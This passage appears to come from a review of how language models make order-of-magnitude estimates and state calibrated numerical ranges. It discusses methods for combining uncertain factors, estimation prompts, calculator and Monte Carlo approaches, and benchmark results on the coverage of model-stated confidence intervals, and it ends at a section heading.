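The size of these correlations is hard to estimate, but a model's answers can reflect them without the model stating them. *IDEA* (2026), a method for yes-or-no decisions, has the model fill in all the undetermined factors together, fifty times. High income then tends to appear alongside stable employment, as it does in life. The same could be done with numbers by repeatedly asking the model for a complete set of factors and multiplying the factors in each set. The spread of the results would still leave out any error that recurs in every set.

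Quadrature also relies on the factors' ranges being well calibrated. Suppose the model's "90%" ranges contain the truth only half the time. If the errors are independent and log-normal, the quadrature range, a factor of 9, will also contain the truth half the time, while the range from multiplying the extremes, a factor of 81, will contain it 82% of the time. Multiplying the extremes can therefore partly make up for ranges that are too narrow, but only by luck, because the effect depends on the number of factors. With ten factors, the range from multiplying the extremes would contain the truth 97% of the time.

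Neither calculation allows for a factor that the estimator forgot. If the question was about a whole year and they left out the 365 days, the right figure on their own assumptions is about 263,000 kilograms, more than four times the top of the wider range. Some omissions are harder to notice, such as the bread that kitchens throw away before it reaches a table. *Numerical Methods for Combining Considerations*, notes for a forecasting course, distinguishes this structural uncertainty from uncertainty about the inputs. Its example is a December 2021 forecast of how many days it would take for hospital cases to peak in the United Kingdom. A table lists how far each input could move the answer. One input, estimated at 200,000 with a 70% range of 150,000 to 250,000, moves it by about a day either way. Such a table can't show how far the answer would move if the formula were wrong.

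### The middle of a range

Someone who has only a lower and an upper bound still needs a single number to multiply. The ordinary average of 80 and 6,480 is 3,280, which is 41 times the lower bound but about half the upper one. The geometric mean, the square root of the two bounds multiplied together, is 720, a factor of 9 from each. It is the midpoint on a log scale, so it is the natural choice when someone is unsure of a quantity's scale and thinks an estimate is as likely to be nine times too high as nine times too low.

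If you use the ordinary average for every factor, the discrepancy grows with each multiplication. For a range from a third of the middle value to three times it, the ordinary average is 5/3 of the middle value. Across four such factors, that multiplies the estimate by (5/3)^4, or about 7.7, taking it from 720 to 5,556 kilograms.

The geometric mean isn't always the right middle, however. Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Risk Guesstimation from Factor Ranges* multiplies a number between 500 and 800 by six fractions, each with its own range. The geometric means multiply to 14.5, close to an "analytical solution" of 14.6, which assumes that all values within a factor's range are equally likely. But 14.6 is the most likely value of the product. The median, which the true value is equally likely to be above or below, is about 20, because spreading the probability evenly on an ordinary scale puts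 more of it near the top of each range.

Estimating an expected total or cost requires the expected value rather than the median. Giving What We Can's *Making practical estimates in cases of large uncertainty* notes that the expected value of a log-normal quantity is higher than the best guess, sometimes much higher, because of the long upper tail. For the bread, the median is 720 kilograms but the expected value is about 1,760.

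### Prompts built on bounds

Fortuna and Bertalanič wrote two prompts that apply these ideas. The bracketing prompt tells the model to state a value that the answer is "CERTAINLY ABOVE", explain why the answer can't be smaller, and do the same for an upper bound. The model then tightens the bound with the weaker argument and reports the geometric mean of the two bounds.

The labelling prompt instead has the model mark each factor as KNOWN, BOUNDED or DROP. The model states the value of a known factor, and for a bounded one it gives a defensible low and high and uses their geometric mean. If it can't bound a factor, it has to rearrange the estimate so that the factor isn't needed. In the bread example, someone with the city's business register could mark the number of restaurants as known. If they had no idea what share of customers get bread, they could drop that factor and estimate the average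 amount left per customer instead. The prompt also requires a check by an independent route, such as an estimate from the amount of bread that bakeries deliver to restaurants. Of the two prompts, this one offers some protection against a forgotten factor, since a second route may not omit the same one.

Both prompts use ranges only as a step towards a single number. The labelling prompt has no instruction to combine the widths of its bounded factors, and Fortuna and Bertalanič scored only the final estimate, so we can't judge the bounds from their results. "Certain" bounds are also not the same as a 90% range. A user who wants a range for the answer has to ask for it, or combine the widths in quadrature by hand.

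The two prompts belonged to the set of five, mentioned in the previous section, that reduced the error of a mixed team's combined estimates by 0.104 orders of magnitude (interval 0.015 to 0.196). The reduction was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. On each question, every model got a different prompt, and the assignment rotated between questions so that every model used every prompt. With the five prompts, 49.4% of single answers were still off by more than a factor of a hundred, compared with 51.5% when all five models got the standard prompt.

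Combining the answers by their median instead of their geometric mean gave a similar gain of 0.092, but the evidence was even weaker (corrected p = 0.306). Even if the gain is real, it can't be attributed to bracketing, because three of the five prompts used neither bracketing nor labels, and mixing five methods may by itself have produced it.

As with the standard prompt, the models had to write the final number first, so the bounds they wrote afterwards could not have affected it.

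Another test added one-line hints to the standard prompt. The last of the six hints listed was to bracket the answer. The error changed by only −0.013 (interval −0.091 to +0.067). This is also weak evidence about bracketing, because each model always got the same hint, so a team of five used at most five of the six and may not have used the bracketing hint.

### Leaving the multiplication to a calculator

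Fortuna and Bertalanič found that models' estimates got worse when a calculator did the multiplication, which suggests that dropped powers of ten are not the main problem. Their prompt told models to list their factors, joined by multiplication and division signs, for the calculator to combine. The error of the combined estimates rose by 0.540 orders of magnitude (interval 0.363 to 0.720), a factor of about 3.5, and the increase was still clearly significant after correction for six tests. The share of answers off by more than a factor of a hundred rose from 51.5% to 66.9%.

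They attribute this to the models choosing the wrong factors or giving them wrong values, which correct arithmetic can't repair. They add that multiplying several wrong factors can give an answer further from the truth than "one wrong intuition". A model that guesses a total directly may avoid an absurd answer such as a billion restaurants, while a calculator multiplies whatever values it is given. In 2021, Kalyan and colleagues had found an extreme case in which a model broke a question down correctly but filled in such poor values that the answer was off by more than three orders of magnitude.

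This reading is plausible, but the calculator prompt also changed the order of the steps. The factors came first and determined the answer, instead of following it as a justification. The experiment therefore compares direct guesses with calculated estimates as much as it compares mental arithmetic with a calculator.

The format was also rigid. The factor list allowed only positive numbers, without words, units, addition or subtraction, and the models had to write it before their explanation and unit check. A quantity that is a sum, such as a restaurant's weekday and weekend customers, didn't fit. A model that wrote 30 for 30% made the answer a hundred times too high, and the calculation had no way to detect the mistake. Some lists could not be combined, and the share of usable answers fell from 99.7% to 93.2%.

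The variance among answers to the same question also rose, from 3.98 to 10.61. This could be because errors multiply when several factors are wrong, but mistakes with percentages and units would also increase the variance.

The two percentages for very large errors may not be strictly comparable, because the published results list the standard prompt for teams of five models and the calculator prompt for teams of three. The difference in team size probably matters little, since a variant with the calculator and the one-line hints, listed for teams of five, also had 66.9%. The rise of 0.540 comes from comparing teams of equal size.

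The same prompt allows a cleaner test because it also required the model to write down the product. Comparing that product with the calculator's for the same factors would show how often the model multiplied incorrectly, with everything else held constant.

Fortuna and Bertalanič then added a list of reference values, including the world's population, the density of steel and the number of seconds in a year. This increased the error by a further 0.279 (interval 0.082 to 0.478). In an earlier study, GPT-3.5 Turbo had gained a lot from having the necessary facts in the prompt, but those facts were chosen for each question. This list was the same for all of them, so a question about uneaten bread came with the density of steel. The models may have worked irrelevant constants into their calculations because the prompt told them to use "these exact values when applicable". The published prompt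 also gives the Earth's radius as 6.371 kilometres, which is too small by a factor of a thousand, though only a few questions can have depended on it. Fortuna and Bertalanič point out that looking up a reference value for each factor remains untested in this setting.

They also added five instructions to the calculator prompt. One was to reason strictly in powers of ten, and its separate effect is unknown. The other four were to use metric, astronomical or imperial units, or to make comparisons with objects such as a Boeing 747 or an Olympic pool.

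### Programs that carry the ranges

A Monte Carlo simulation can carry ranges through a calculation without a formula for combining them. A program draws a random value for each factor from its distribution, calculates the answer, and repeats this thousands of times. The 5% and 95% quantiles of the results form a 90% range. The method works for products, sums and more complicated formulas. If two factors depend on the same assumption, the program can draw a value for that assumption once and use it for both. The international metrology committee JCGM (2023) lists this "propagation of distributions" alongside the older rules for combining uncertainties.

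Language models can write such programs. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), a study of whether models can do probabilistic inference, reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly set up a problem that had no exact solution and described how to simulate it. Once it had access to Python, the model wrote a correct Monte Carlo program, and the result matched the reference answer to within sampling noise. This was a single problem, and the model was given the distributions of the inputs, which it would have to come up with itself in a Fermi problem.

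Squiggle AI uses a language model to turn a plain question into a program in Squiggle. The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a small nonprofit, had earlier created Squiggle and describes it as a "special-purpose programming language for probabilistic estimation". QURI's *Introducing Squiggle AI*, from early 2025, explains that the model, at that time Claude 3.5 Sonnet, writes a first version of the program and corrects it until it runs. The model can then check the results, change anything that looks suspicious, and improve the documentation. A typical program had 100 to 200 lines, took between 20 seconds and 3 minutes to write, and cost between 10 and 35 cents.

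In one of the published examples, the program estimates that the messaging service Slack would return about ten times its cost to a ten-person nonprofit. The estimate depends on the assumption that a searchable chat history saves each user one to four hours a month. The code carries that range through correctly, whether or not the range is sensible. In another example, the program estimates that a billion dollars would add 8 million years of healthy life if given to the Against Malaria Foundation and 9,000 if given to the restoration of Notre-Dame. The ratio is almost 900, so malaria prevention would still add more years if the comparison were wrong by a factor of a hundred.

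QURI did not measure the quality of the programs quantitatively, partly because nobody knows the true cost-effectiveness of most of the things people asked about. The evidence for the tool is about convenience. Ozzie Gooen, QURI's founder and the tool's main user, found that building a model with it took him 10 to 30 minutes instead of two or three hours, and about 20 workshop participants strongly preferred the tool to writing the code themselves. QURI acknowledges that the ranges were often much too narrow despite warnings in the prompts, that the programs often left out important considerations, and that different runs often reached very different results.

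A single program's range reflects only the uncertainty that its author wrote into it. If two programs for the same question give ranges that barely overlap, at least one program has too narrow a range or is missing something. QURI recommends generating two to four programs per question. *Large Language Bayes* (2025) turns this into a formal method that has a language model write many probabilistic programs for the same problem and takes a weighted average of their results. The method uses observed data to weight the programs, but a Fermi problem usually comes with none. Averaging also can't restore a factor that every program left out.

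In February 2025 QURI offered a $300 prize for the best Fermi estimate made with AI, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the judges. According to the *Evaluation Results*, entries earned points for surprise, relevance, robustness and quality, so the contest did not measure accuracy either. Gooen later moved Squiggle AI to newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, and reported better code in initial tests. In June 2026 QURI stopped doing research and developing new software, but it still runs the website that hosts Squiggle AI. To evaluate such a tool properly, researchers would ask it questions with known answers and measure the coverage and interval scores of its ranges. Preferably, they would compare these scores with those of the same model when asked directly for a range.

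## Asking for a range at a stated confidence level

A user can ask the model directly for a 90% range instead of working through factors and their ranges. News forecasts are a good way to test such ranges because a model can't have memorised an answer that became known only after its training. Qin and Andriushchenko's QuantSightBench, published in April 2026, applies this test with 1,000 questions that an automated pipeline generated from news articles. The answers date from September 2025 to January 2026, and the 11 models they tested all had documented knowledge cutoffs before September 2025.

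One question asks for the silver market's supply deficit in 2025, which turned out to be 117.6 million ounces. Business, finance and technology make up about a quarter of the questions, and politics almost a fifth. Some questions hardly require forecasting. One asks how much climate finance developed nations have agreed to provide each year by 2035, but they had already agreed on 300 billion dollars at a summit in November 2024. Another asks for the confirmed deaths in the Air India crash of June 2025, a figure that was public within weeks. Models with such answers in their training data or search results can give narrow ranges that are still correct, so coverage on the uncertain questions is probably lower than the averages below.

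Qin and Andriushchenko used three settings. In the first, the model received only the question. In the second, it also received some background. In the third, which produced the main results, it could run unlimited searches of about 320,000 news articles from January to August 2025, with up to five articles per search. The prompt for this setting called the model a "calibrated forecasting assistant" and instructed it to use wide ranges if it found nothing relevant, which encouraged some caution.

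### Values near zero

The benchmark applies the interval score to logarithms, so the score for each 90% range is its width plus 20 times the distance by which it misses. This suits market sizes and populations but works badly for quantities near zero. On a base-10 log scale, a forecast that inflation will be between 0.1% and 0.5% has a width of 0.70, while a forecast of 20.1% to 20.5% has a width of only 0.009, although both span 0.4 percentage points. If inflation turns out to be 0.05%, the first forecast misses by 0.05 percentage points and receives a penalty of 6, the same as a range that starts at 100,000 customers for a market of 50,000.

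Qin and Andriushchenko found that several models scored poorly when the true value was between 0 and 1. They suggest that rates and percentages require a different kind of reasoning, but the scoring method alone could produce this pattern.

Greenberg noted that log scores don't work for zero or negative values, yet a lower bound of zero is sensible for quantities such as the number of medals a country will win. The published formula has no rule for these cases. Replacing a zero with 0.001 instead of 1 makes the range three orders of magnitude wider, so anyone who reuses the score should set a rule beforehand.

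### Stating the level or leaving it out

Qin and Andriushchenko also tested the wording directly by running two models with search, once asking for a 90% range and once for a range with no stated level.

| Model | Level in the prompt | Coverage | Log interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | None | 68.24% | 11.44 |
| GPT-5.4 | 90% | 75.33% | 7.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 66.99% | 10.71 |
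| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 73.60% | 7.00 |

Coverage rose by 7.1 points for GPT-5.4 and 6.6 points for Opus 4.6. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because these gains would be more than three times their standard error even if the two prompts had been tried on separate sets of 1,000 questions. This is stronger evidence for a particular wording than any available for the powers-of-ten instruction, although it comes from only two models.

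If the models' log errors had followed a bell curve, GPT-5.4's gain from 68% to 75% coverage would have required ranges only about 16% wider. Reaching 90% would have required widening them by another 42%, and probably more, because real forecasts produce more extreme errors than a bell curve does.

GPT-5.4's score improved by more than the coverage figures suggest. It fell by 4.12 even though the ranges became wider, which raises the score. Each log unit by which a range misses the truth adds 20 to the score, so the average miss must have shrunk by at least 0.21 log units per question. If all of that had come from the 7% of questions on which the range newly contained the truth, the old ranges would have missed by an average of 2.9 log units on those questions, which is a factor of 18 if the logarithms are natural and about 800 if they are base 10. More likely, many of the ranges that still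 missed also came closer.

Unlabelled ranges, like GPT-5.1's for Montreal, can't be checked for calibration, because 68% coverage would be perfect for 68% ranges but poor for 90% ranges. The interval score also requires a stated level, because its penalty for a miss depends on it. Qin and Andriushchenko evidently judged the unlabelled ranges as 90% ranges. If a model had meant them as 70% ranges, the appropriate penalty factor would have been 6.7 instead of 20. Part of the improvement in the score therefore comes from telling the models which level they will be judged at. Naming a level is also useful in practice because it specifies how much certainty the user wants and what the bounds are supposed to mean.

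### How far the ranges fell short

When the prompt stated the confidence level, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best coverage, at 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4%, GLM-4.7 at 62.7% and DeepSeek v3.2 at 61.5%. Even Gemini's ranges missed about one time in five, twice as often as they should have.

Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, but not on every measure. GPT-5.4's coverage was 0.7 points higher than GPT-5.1's, which is within the noise, and GPT-5.1 had the better interval score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had coverage of 68.0% and a relatively poor interval score. Qin and Andriushchenko attribute this to ranges that were wide and still missed, so widening every range would not be a good fix for that model.

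They also asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro for 80%, 90% and 95% ranges, with background information but no search access. All three models gave wider ranges at higher confidence levels, but coverage was always below the requested level, and the shortfall grew as the level rose. In the older models that Epstein and colleagues tested, coverage often stopped rising.

The interval score improved at the higher levels for GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.5 and worsened for Gemini 3 Pro. The improvement is surprising because the penalty for a miss should double between 90% and 95%. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster with bell-shaped log errors would score about 13% worse on average at 95% than at 90%. Qin and Andriushchenko may have used the same penalty factor for all three levels. If so, the improvement would mean only that the wider ranges were better 90% ranges than the ones the models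 gave when asked for 90%.

### More thinking, more reading

Users can choose how much a reasoning model thinks before answering. Qin and Andriushchenko varied the amount of thinking for four models in the background setting, asking for 90% ranges.

| Model | Coverage, low effort | Medium | High | Score, low effort | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 77.10% | 78.38% | 75.98% | 7.43 | 6.97 | 7.42 |
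| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.36% | 69.72% | 72.55% | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.93% | 71.35% | 72.66% | 8.35 | 8.12 | 7.80 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.10% | – | 65.03% | 8.62 | – | 8.29 |

Only Opus 4.5 improved by clearly more than chance would explain, gaining 7.2 points from low to high effort. The other two models gained about as much from two extra words in the prompt. For GPT-5.1, the differences are small and in both directions.

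In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models for population statistics with 95% ranges, such as the share of Germans who are extremely conscientious. The 400 questions came from four datasets on personality, health and jobs. Coverage, the share of ranges that contained the true value, was between 9% and 44%, depending on the model and the effort setting. Across the nine models that could think before answering, higher effort widened the ranges relative to the estimates but did not significantly change coverage.

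The effort comparison is flawed because the models did not answer the same questions at each setting. DeepSeek's reasoning model used up its smallest thinking allowance and left 88.8% of the questions unanswered. Gemini 3 Pro left 21.5% unanswered at low effort and none at high effort. The questions they answered at low effort tended to be easier, which may hide a benefit from thinking longer.

The two studies got very different results, even though they tested some of the same models. Opus 4.5 covered 65% to 73% of the answers with its 90% ranges for news forecasts, but only about 43% with its 95% ranges for population statistics. The wording may be part of the reason. Hobor and colleagues asked for "a 95% confidence interval", which in survey research usually means the sampling error. For a survey of several thousand people, that is only one or two percentage points. A model that interpreted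 the request this way would give a narrow range even if it was very uncertain about the percentage. The question about Germans also doesn't define "extremely high", so a model could be using a different cut-off. Nobody seems to have tested whether asking for a range that contains the true value, allowing for all of the model's uncertainty, would give better results.

Background information generally improved both coverage and the interval score in QuantSightBench. Qin and Andriushchenko report a further improvement from search, mostly for open-weight models such as GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek v3.2. But GPT-5.1's coverage was 74.6% with search, lower than at any effort level with background alone, and Sonnet 4.5's was 68.0%, lower than in any of its three results without search. One possible reason is that after reading several articles, a model gives a narrower range than they justify, though the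 published averages can't confirm this.

Search can also make the estimates themselves worse. When Hobor and colleagues let models search the web, Claude Sonnet 4.5's median error rose by 140% and Gemini 3 Pro's by 77%. GPT-5.2's error roughly halved, but this change was measured on only 32 questions and was not statistically significant. The researchers had calculated the statistics from raw data so that no published source would list them. A search could therefore find only related figures, for another age group or definition, which may have drawn the models away from better guesses. In news forecasting, by contrast, an article may contain last year's value or even the answer.

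### Why large numbers are missed more often

Coverage falls as the true value grows. When the answer was between 1 and 10, most models in QuantSightBench covered it more than 80% of the time. When it was above 100,000, most covered it less than 65% of the time, and several less than 50%. The interval scores for these large values were above 10 for most models and reached 23.7 for Gemini 3 Pro. Qin and Andriushchenko conclude that scale awareness is a key bottleneck, though several other explanations are possible.

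If questions are sorted by their true value, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's ranges will miss more often in the group with the largest values. That group contains more than its share of questions whose outcomes were unexpectedly high, and these outcomes are more likely to exceed the upper bound. The effect is probably small. If a calibrated forecaster's estimates vary between questions with a standard deviation of 2 orders of magnitude, and its errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, coverage falls only from 90% to 87% for true values two standard deviations above the average.

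The size of the number also depends on the units. The silver deficit is recorded as 117.6 because the question asks for millions of ounces. In ounces, it would fall in the group above 100,000. Rewriting each question in larger and smaller units would be a simple test of scale awareness. If coverage dropped when the same quantity appeared as 117,600,000, that would mean the models have trouble with large numbers themselves.

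Mistakes with units could account for much of the rise in the interval score. If the answer should be in people and the model writes 3.4 instead of 3.4 million, the range misses by about six orders of magnitude, which adds 120 to that question's score in base-10 logarithms. One such mistake in every ten questions would add 12 to the average, about half of Gemini 3 Pro's score for the largest values. Wider ranges would do little to correct these failures to keep track of powers of ten.

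Questions with small answers may also be easier. Many of the answers are counts with few plausible values, such as the goals in a match, where a range of 1 to 3 covers three of the handful of likely results. Sales and attendance figures have many more plausible values. But difficulty alone can't explain low coverage, because a calibrated forecaster would give wider ranges on harder questions and still cover 90% of the answers. The models must also have failed to widen their ranges enough.

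A result on searching makes this combination plausible. Across all models, coverage fell from about 86% on questions for which the model searched once to 65% when it searched five times. Qin and Andriushchenko think the models searched more when a question was harder, which is more likely than that reading more articles lowered coverage so much. If they are right, difficulty can produce a drop as large as the one for large numbers, even if scale itself poses no special problem. To separate the effects of difficulty and scale, the researchers would have to compare large and small quantities that are equally hard to predict.

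### Harder and easier questions

The ranges seem to widen when questions are harder. Qin and Andriushchenko found that, for every model, the ranges were wider where the error, measured from the middle of the range, was larger. The strength of this relationship varied a great deal between models.

Their method exaggerates it, though, because they divided both the width and the error by the true value. Suppose a model answers "100 to 300" to every question. If the true value is 200, its relative width is 1 and its error is 0. If the true value is 50, its relative width is 4 and its error is 3. The ranges appear to widen as the errors grow, although the model gives the same answer every time. Comparing the log width of each range with the log error of its midpoint would avoid this problem.

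*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence that some models recognise hard questions. Its LifeEval test reverses the usual request: it fixes the width of the range and has the model state its confidence. The model is given a person's sex and current age, estimates their age at death, and states the probability that the estimate is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables give the correct probability. A wider margin makes the question easier without changing anything else.

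With a margin of one year, the 11 models were on average 34.2% confident, but the true probability was 9.6%. Averaged over all margins, the five reasoning models were well calibrated, with 53.5% confidence and a 54.2% success rate. The six chat models, which answer without a separate thinking stage, had 66.5% confidence and a 52.8% success rate.

Michael and colleagues also measured how much overconfidence grew with difficulty, on a scale where 0 means that confidence follows difficulty exactly and 1 means that it doesn't respond at all. The reasoning models averaged 0.17 and the chat models 0.73. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996, so its confidence, which averaged about 80%, hardly depended on how wide the margin was. Most of these models date from 2024 or 2025, and they had to give a probability instead of bounds, so the results don't show how well current models choose the width of a range.

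The models in this study were overconfident overall: across six sets of questions, they were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time. But on science quizzes and reading comprehension, which most of them found easy, all but the smallest Llama model were underconfident. Hobor and colleagues cite earlier work by Wen and colleagues that found the same pattern in larger models, whereas smaller ones were overconfident throughout.

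Noise alone can explain some underconfidence on easy questions. If a model gets 98% of the answers right, its stated confidence can be at most two points too high, but it can be far too low, so any uncertainty about how sure it should be will lower its average stated confidence. Michael and colleagues point out that psychologists have long found the same pattern in people.

Underconfidence could lead a model to give needlessly wide ranges. The United Nations has 193 member states, and a model that can recall this number but answers "185 to 200, with 90% confidence" gives the user a less useful answer. It is unclear how often this happens, because the evidence of underconfidence comes from probabilities attached to answers rather than from ranges. In QuantSightBench, coverage was below 90% even on the questions that needed only one search, so the ranges there were not too wide on average,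 though some may have been needlessly wide while others were too narrow. It seems sensible to ask for a range only when the model has to estimate, and to let it give a single number when it can recall the answer.

### Models released since April 2026

The models in QuantSightBench are no longer the strongest, and comparable coverage figures for their successors are hard to find. Between June and August 2026, FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents, tested newer models on a set of questions that included 371 numerical ones. It scored the models' full probability distributions, with lower scores being better. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.128, GPT-6 Astra 0.130 and Claude Opus 4.8 0.135, each with a margin of error of about 0.01. The score combines accuracy and calibration, so a model can improve it by making better estimates even if its ranges remain too narrow. These results therefore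 don't show whether a newer model's 90% ranges can be trusted.

Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026), in *CausalDS*, checked the ranges of newer models, but on a different task. They tested twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3, on invented datasets with a story about where the data came from. The models could write and run programs to analyse the data. For many questions, they had to estimate the effect of one thing on another, such as irrigation on soil erosion, and give a 95% range. The researchers knew the true effects because they had generated the data.

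Coverage was below 95% on both exams, and ranges were the weakest area for every model. GPT-6 Astra came first on the exam modelled on real datasets but fourth on the harder one, because its ranges were poor when the measurements were very noisy.

Leban and colleagues report that in three quarters of the misses, the range was centred on the truth but too narrow. Their criterion for "centred on the truth" is lenient for small effects, because they divide the error by one plus a measure of the effect's size, which makes errors on those effects look minor. In one case, the true effect was −0.121 and Fable 5.1 estimated −0.017, with a range from −0.048 to 0.013. The estimate was a seventh of the true effect, but its error counted as only 0.09, well under the 0.25 limit for an acceptable estimate.

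The models also calculated these ranges rather than estimating them by judgment. In 95% of the failed analyses, they used a standard formula or the bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on many random resamples of the data and takes the spread of the results. Both methods capture the uncertainty that comes from having a limited number of observations, but not an error that affects all the observations alike, such as noisy measurements that make an effect look smaller than it is. In the case above, all eight leading models missed the true effect in each of three attempts.

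## Whether the range widens when more confidence is asked for

A person who gives both a 60% and a 95% range for the same quantity should make the 95% range much wider. If their log errors follow a bell curve, it has to be 2.3 times as wide on the log scale. Someone who puts a festival's attendance between 50,000 and 200,000 with 60% confidence should widen this to roughly 20,000 to 500,000 for 95%.

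A simple test is to ask a language model the same questions at several confidence levels and see whether the width and coverage of its ranges rise. This distinguishes two faults that can look the same at a single level. If a model's ranges are always half as wide as they should be, they will contain the truth 33% of the time at the 60% level and 67% of the time at the 95% level. Its ranges widen when more confidence is requested, but they are too narrow. A model that gives the same ranges whatever the requested level might also reach 67% at the 95% level, but it will get 67% at the 60% level too.

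### GPT-3 and the copied example

In his bachelor's thesis, *Verbal Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Numeric Values with GPT-3*, Braun (2022) ran an early version of the test. He put 250 factual questions to four sizes of GPT-3, using three prompts and eleven confidence levels from 0% to 100%, for a total of 33,000 requests.

For the two larger models, Curie and Davinci, coverage hardly changed with the confidence level requested. Davinci's single answers had been exactly right 65% of the time, and its ranges contained the right answer about as often. Its ranges also didn't get wider at higher levels, and half of its 100% ranges had a width of 1 or less. One exception was its 100% range for the number of gold rings in "The Twelve Days of Christmas", which ran from 0 to 100 million.

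The two smaller models seemed to do better with the longest prompt. Ada, the smallest, had coverage of 21% at the 10% level and 80% at the 80% level. But that prompt illustrated the answer format with a range from 50 to 2000, which the small models often copied. This range happened to contain many of the correct answers, and the share of copied ranges had a correlation of 0.96 with coverage. When Braun changed the example to a range from 20 to 50, which contained none of the answers, Ada's average coverage fell from 49% to 17%.

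So rising coverage does not prove that a model understands confidence levels. Anyone who writes such a prompt should also leave out example ranges, or at least check whether the model repeats them.

### Finance, medicine and general knowledge

*Gauging Overprecision in LLMs* (Bahaj, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger test, run in April 2025 on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models that have since been replaced by newer ones. The test used 6,926 questions with numerical answers from three sources: company financial reports (FinQA), medical exams, and MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Each model answered every question five times at each of five confidence levels. The prompt explained what the two bounds meant, stated the confidence level, and told the model to give a wider range the less sure it was. A second version of the prompt also asked for step-by-step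 reasoning.

The table gives coverage, in per cent, at the lowest and highest levels.

| Questions | Model | Plain, 60% | Plain, 95% | Step by step, 60% | Step by step, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.42 | 6.16 | 7.55 | 7.04 |
| FinQA | GPT-4o-mini | 17.04 | 21.14 | 19.75 | 21.54 |
| Medical | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 49.42 | 48.28 | 48.68 | 48.48 |
| Medical | GPT-4o-mini | 60.39 | 60.31 | 66.91 | 68.49 |
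| MMLU | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 60.03 | 59.40 | 58.72 | 57.68 |
| MMLU | GPT-4o-mini | 68.85 | 67.05 | 81.21 | 79.56 |

If the ranges were perfectly calibrated, coverage would rise by 35 points between the two confidence levels, but it fell slightly in nine of the twelve comparisons. The largest gain was 4.1 points, for GPT-4o-mini on FinQA with the plain prompt. With 3,262 questions, that gain is too large to attribute to chance, but it is far short of 35 points.

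GPT-4o-mini's medical ranges had the same coverage whether the prompt asked for 60% or 95% confidence, so they look perfectly calibrated at 60% and much too narrow at 95%. With step-by-step reasoning, its MMLU ranges covered 81% of the answers when the prompt asked for only 60%. Whether these models seem overconfident or underconfident depends largely on the confidence level requested.

Some of this flatness is reasonable. For example, one question is how many doses of the oral typhoid vaccine Ty21a doctors recommend. A model that can answer this correctly should answer three at every confidence level, and if it can answer most of the questions correctly, its coverage can't fall to 60%. This doesn't justify the low coverage at 95%, where the ranges missed about a third of the MMLU answers and a larger share of the medical ones.

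The very low coverage on FinQA may reflect the questions as much as the models. The published outline of the prompt has a place for the question but none for the financial report it refers to, so the models may have had to guess a company's figures. In that case, a range that reflected their uncertainty would have been extremely wide.

### What step-by-step reasoning changed

Step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o-mini's average coverage over the five levels from 68.0% to 80.5% on MMLU, from 60.3% to 67.5% on the medical questions, and from 18.3% to 20.2% on FinQA. GPT-3.5 Turbo lost a point on MMLU and gained less than a point on each of the other two sets.

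Step-by-step reasoning probably raised coverage by improving the answers, and it doesn't seem to have made the model better at choosing how wide a range to give. On MMLU, coverage rose by about as much at the 60% level, where the ranges were already wide enough, as at the 95% level. A measure of relative width in the appendix also suggests this, because GPT-4o-mini's MMLU ranges were somewhat narrower with step-by-step reasoning than without it.

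### Did the ranges get wider at all?

Bahaj and colleagues conclude that the length of a range has no correlation with the confidence level, and suggest that the models either don't understand confidence or can't adjust theirs when told to. The correlations in their main results are between −0.009 and 0.012. But they correlated the level with the raw width, upper bound minus lower bound, across questions with answers of very different sizes, the largest of which is almost ten trillion in the MMLU set.

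Such a correlation would be close to zero even for a model that followed the instruction well. Suppose a model answers a thousand questions at both 60% and 95% confidence, and its ranges are always three times as wide at 95%. If one question has an answer in the trillions, its ranges will be far wider than the rest, and differences between questions will account for nearly all the variation in width. The correlation between confidence level and width would be only 0.014.

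The appendix has a relative measure, which divides the width by whichever bound is larger in absolute size. This removes the problem of scale but barely distinguishes between ranges that span several orders of magnitude. A range from 100 to 10,000 scores 0.99, and a range from 100 to a million, which is twice as wide on a log scale, scores 0.9999. More importantly, Bahaj and colleagues averaged the measure over all five confidence levels, so the results don't show whether the models widened their ranges when asked for more confidence. They compared only question sets, models and prompts. The ranges were widest on FinQA and narrowest on MMLU, which suggests that the models gave wider ranges on subjects they knew less about.

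A better measure would divide the log width of a model's 95% range by the log width of its 60% range for the same question. For a good forecaster with bell-shaped errors, this ratio should be about 2.3. Without this measure, the case against these models depends on coverage, which is strong evidence but doesn't rule out that some ranges widened and still missed the true value.

### Asking the model to improve its own ranges

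Bahaj and colleagues also tried self-refinement, in which a model revises its earlier work. They gave GPT-4o-mini a question with three of its earlier ranges and their confidence levels. They described the ranges as answers from "a group of people" and asked the model to choose the most likely range, then propose a new one.

| Questions | Original ranges | Chosen | Newly proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
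| FinQA | 18.29% | 18.08% | 14.88% |
| Medical | 60.30% | 60.64% | 51.04% |
| MMLU | 68.04% | 67.51% | 58.86% |

Choosing made almost no difference, and the new ranges were clearly worse. Showing the model nine ranges from mixed confidence levels gave similar results. The model may have narrowed the range because a request to find the most likely answer and improve on it may sound like a request for more precision. This is a guess, because Bahaj and colleagues don't report the widths of the new ranges.

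The paper contrasts this result with studies of people, whose ranges improve when they see what others answered. But other people make different mistakes, while GPT-4o-mini was shown its own answers attributed to someone else.

### FermiEval

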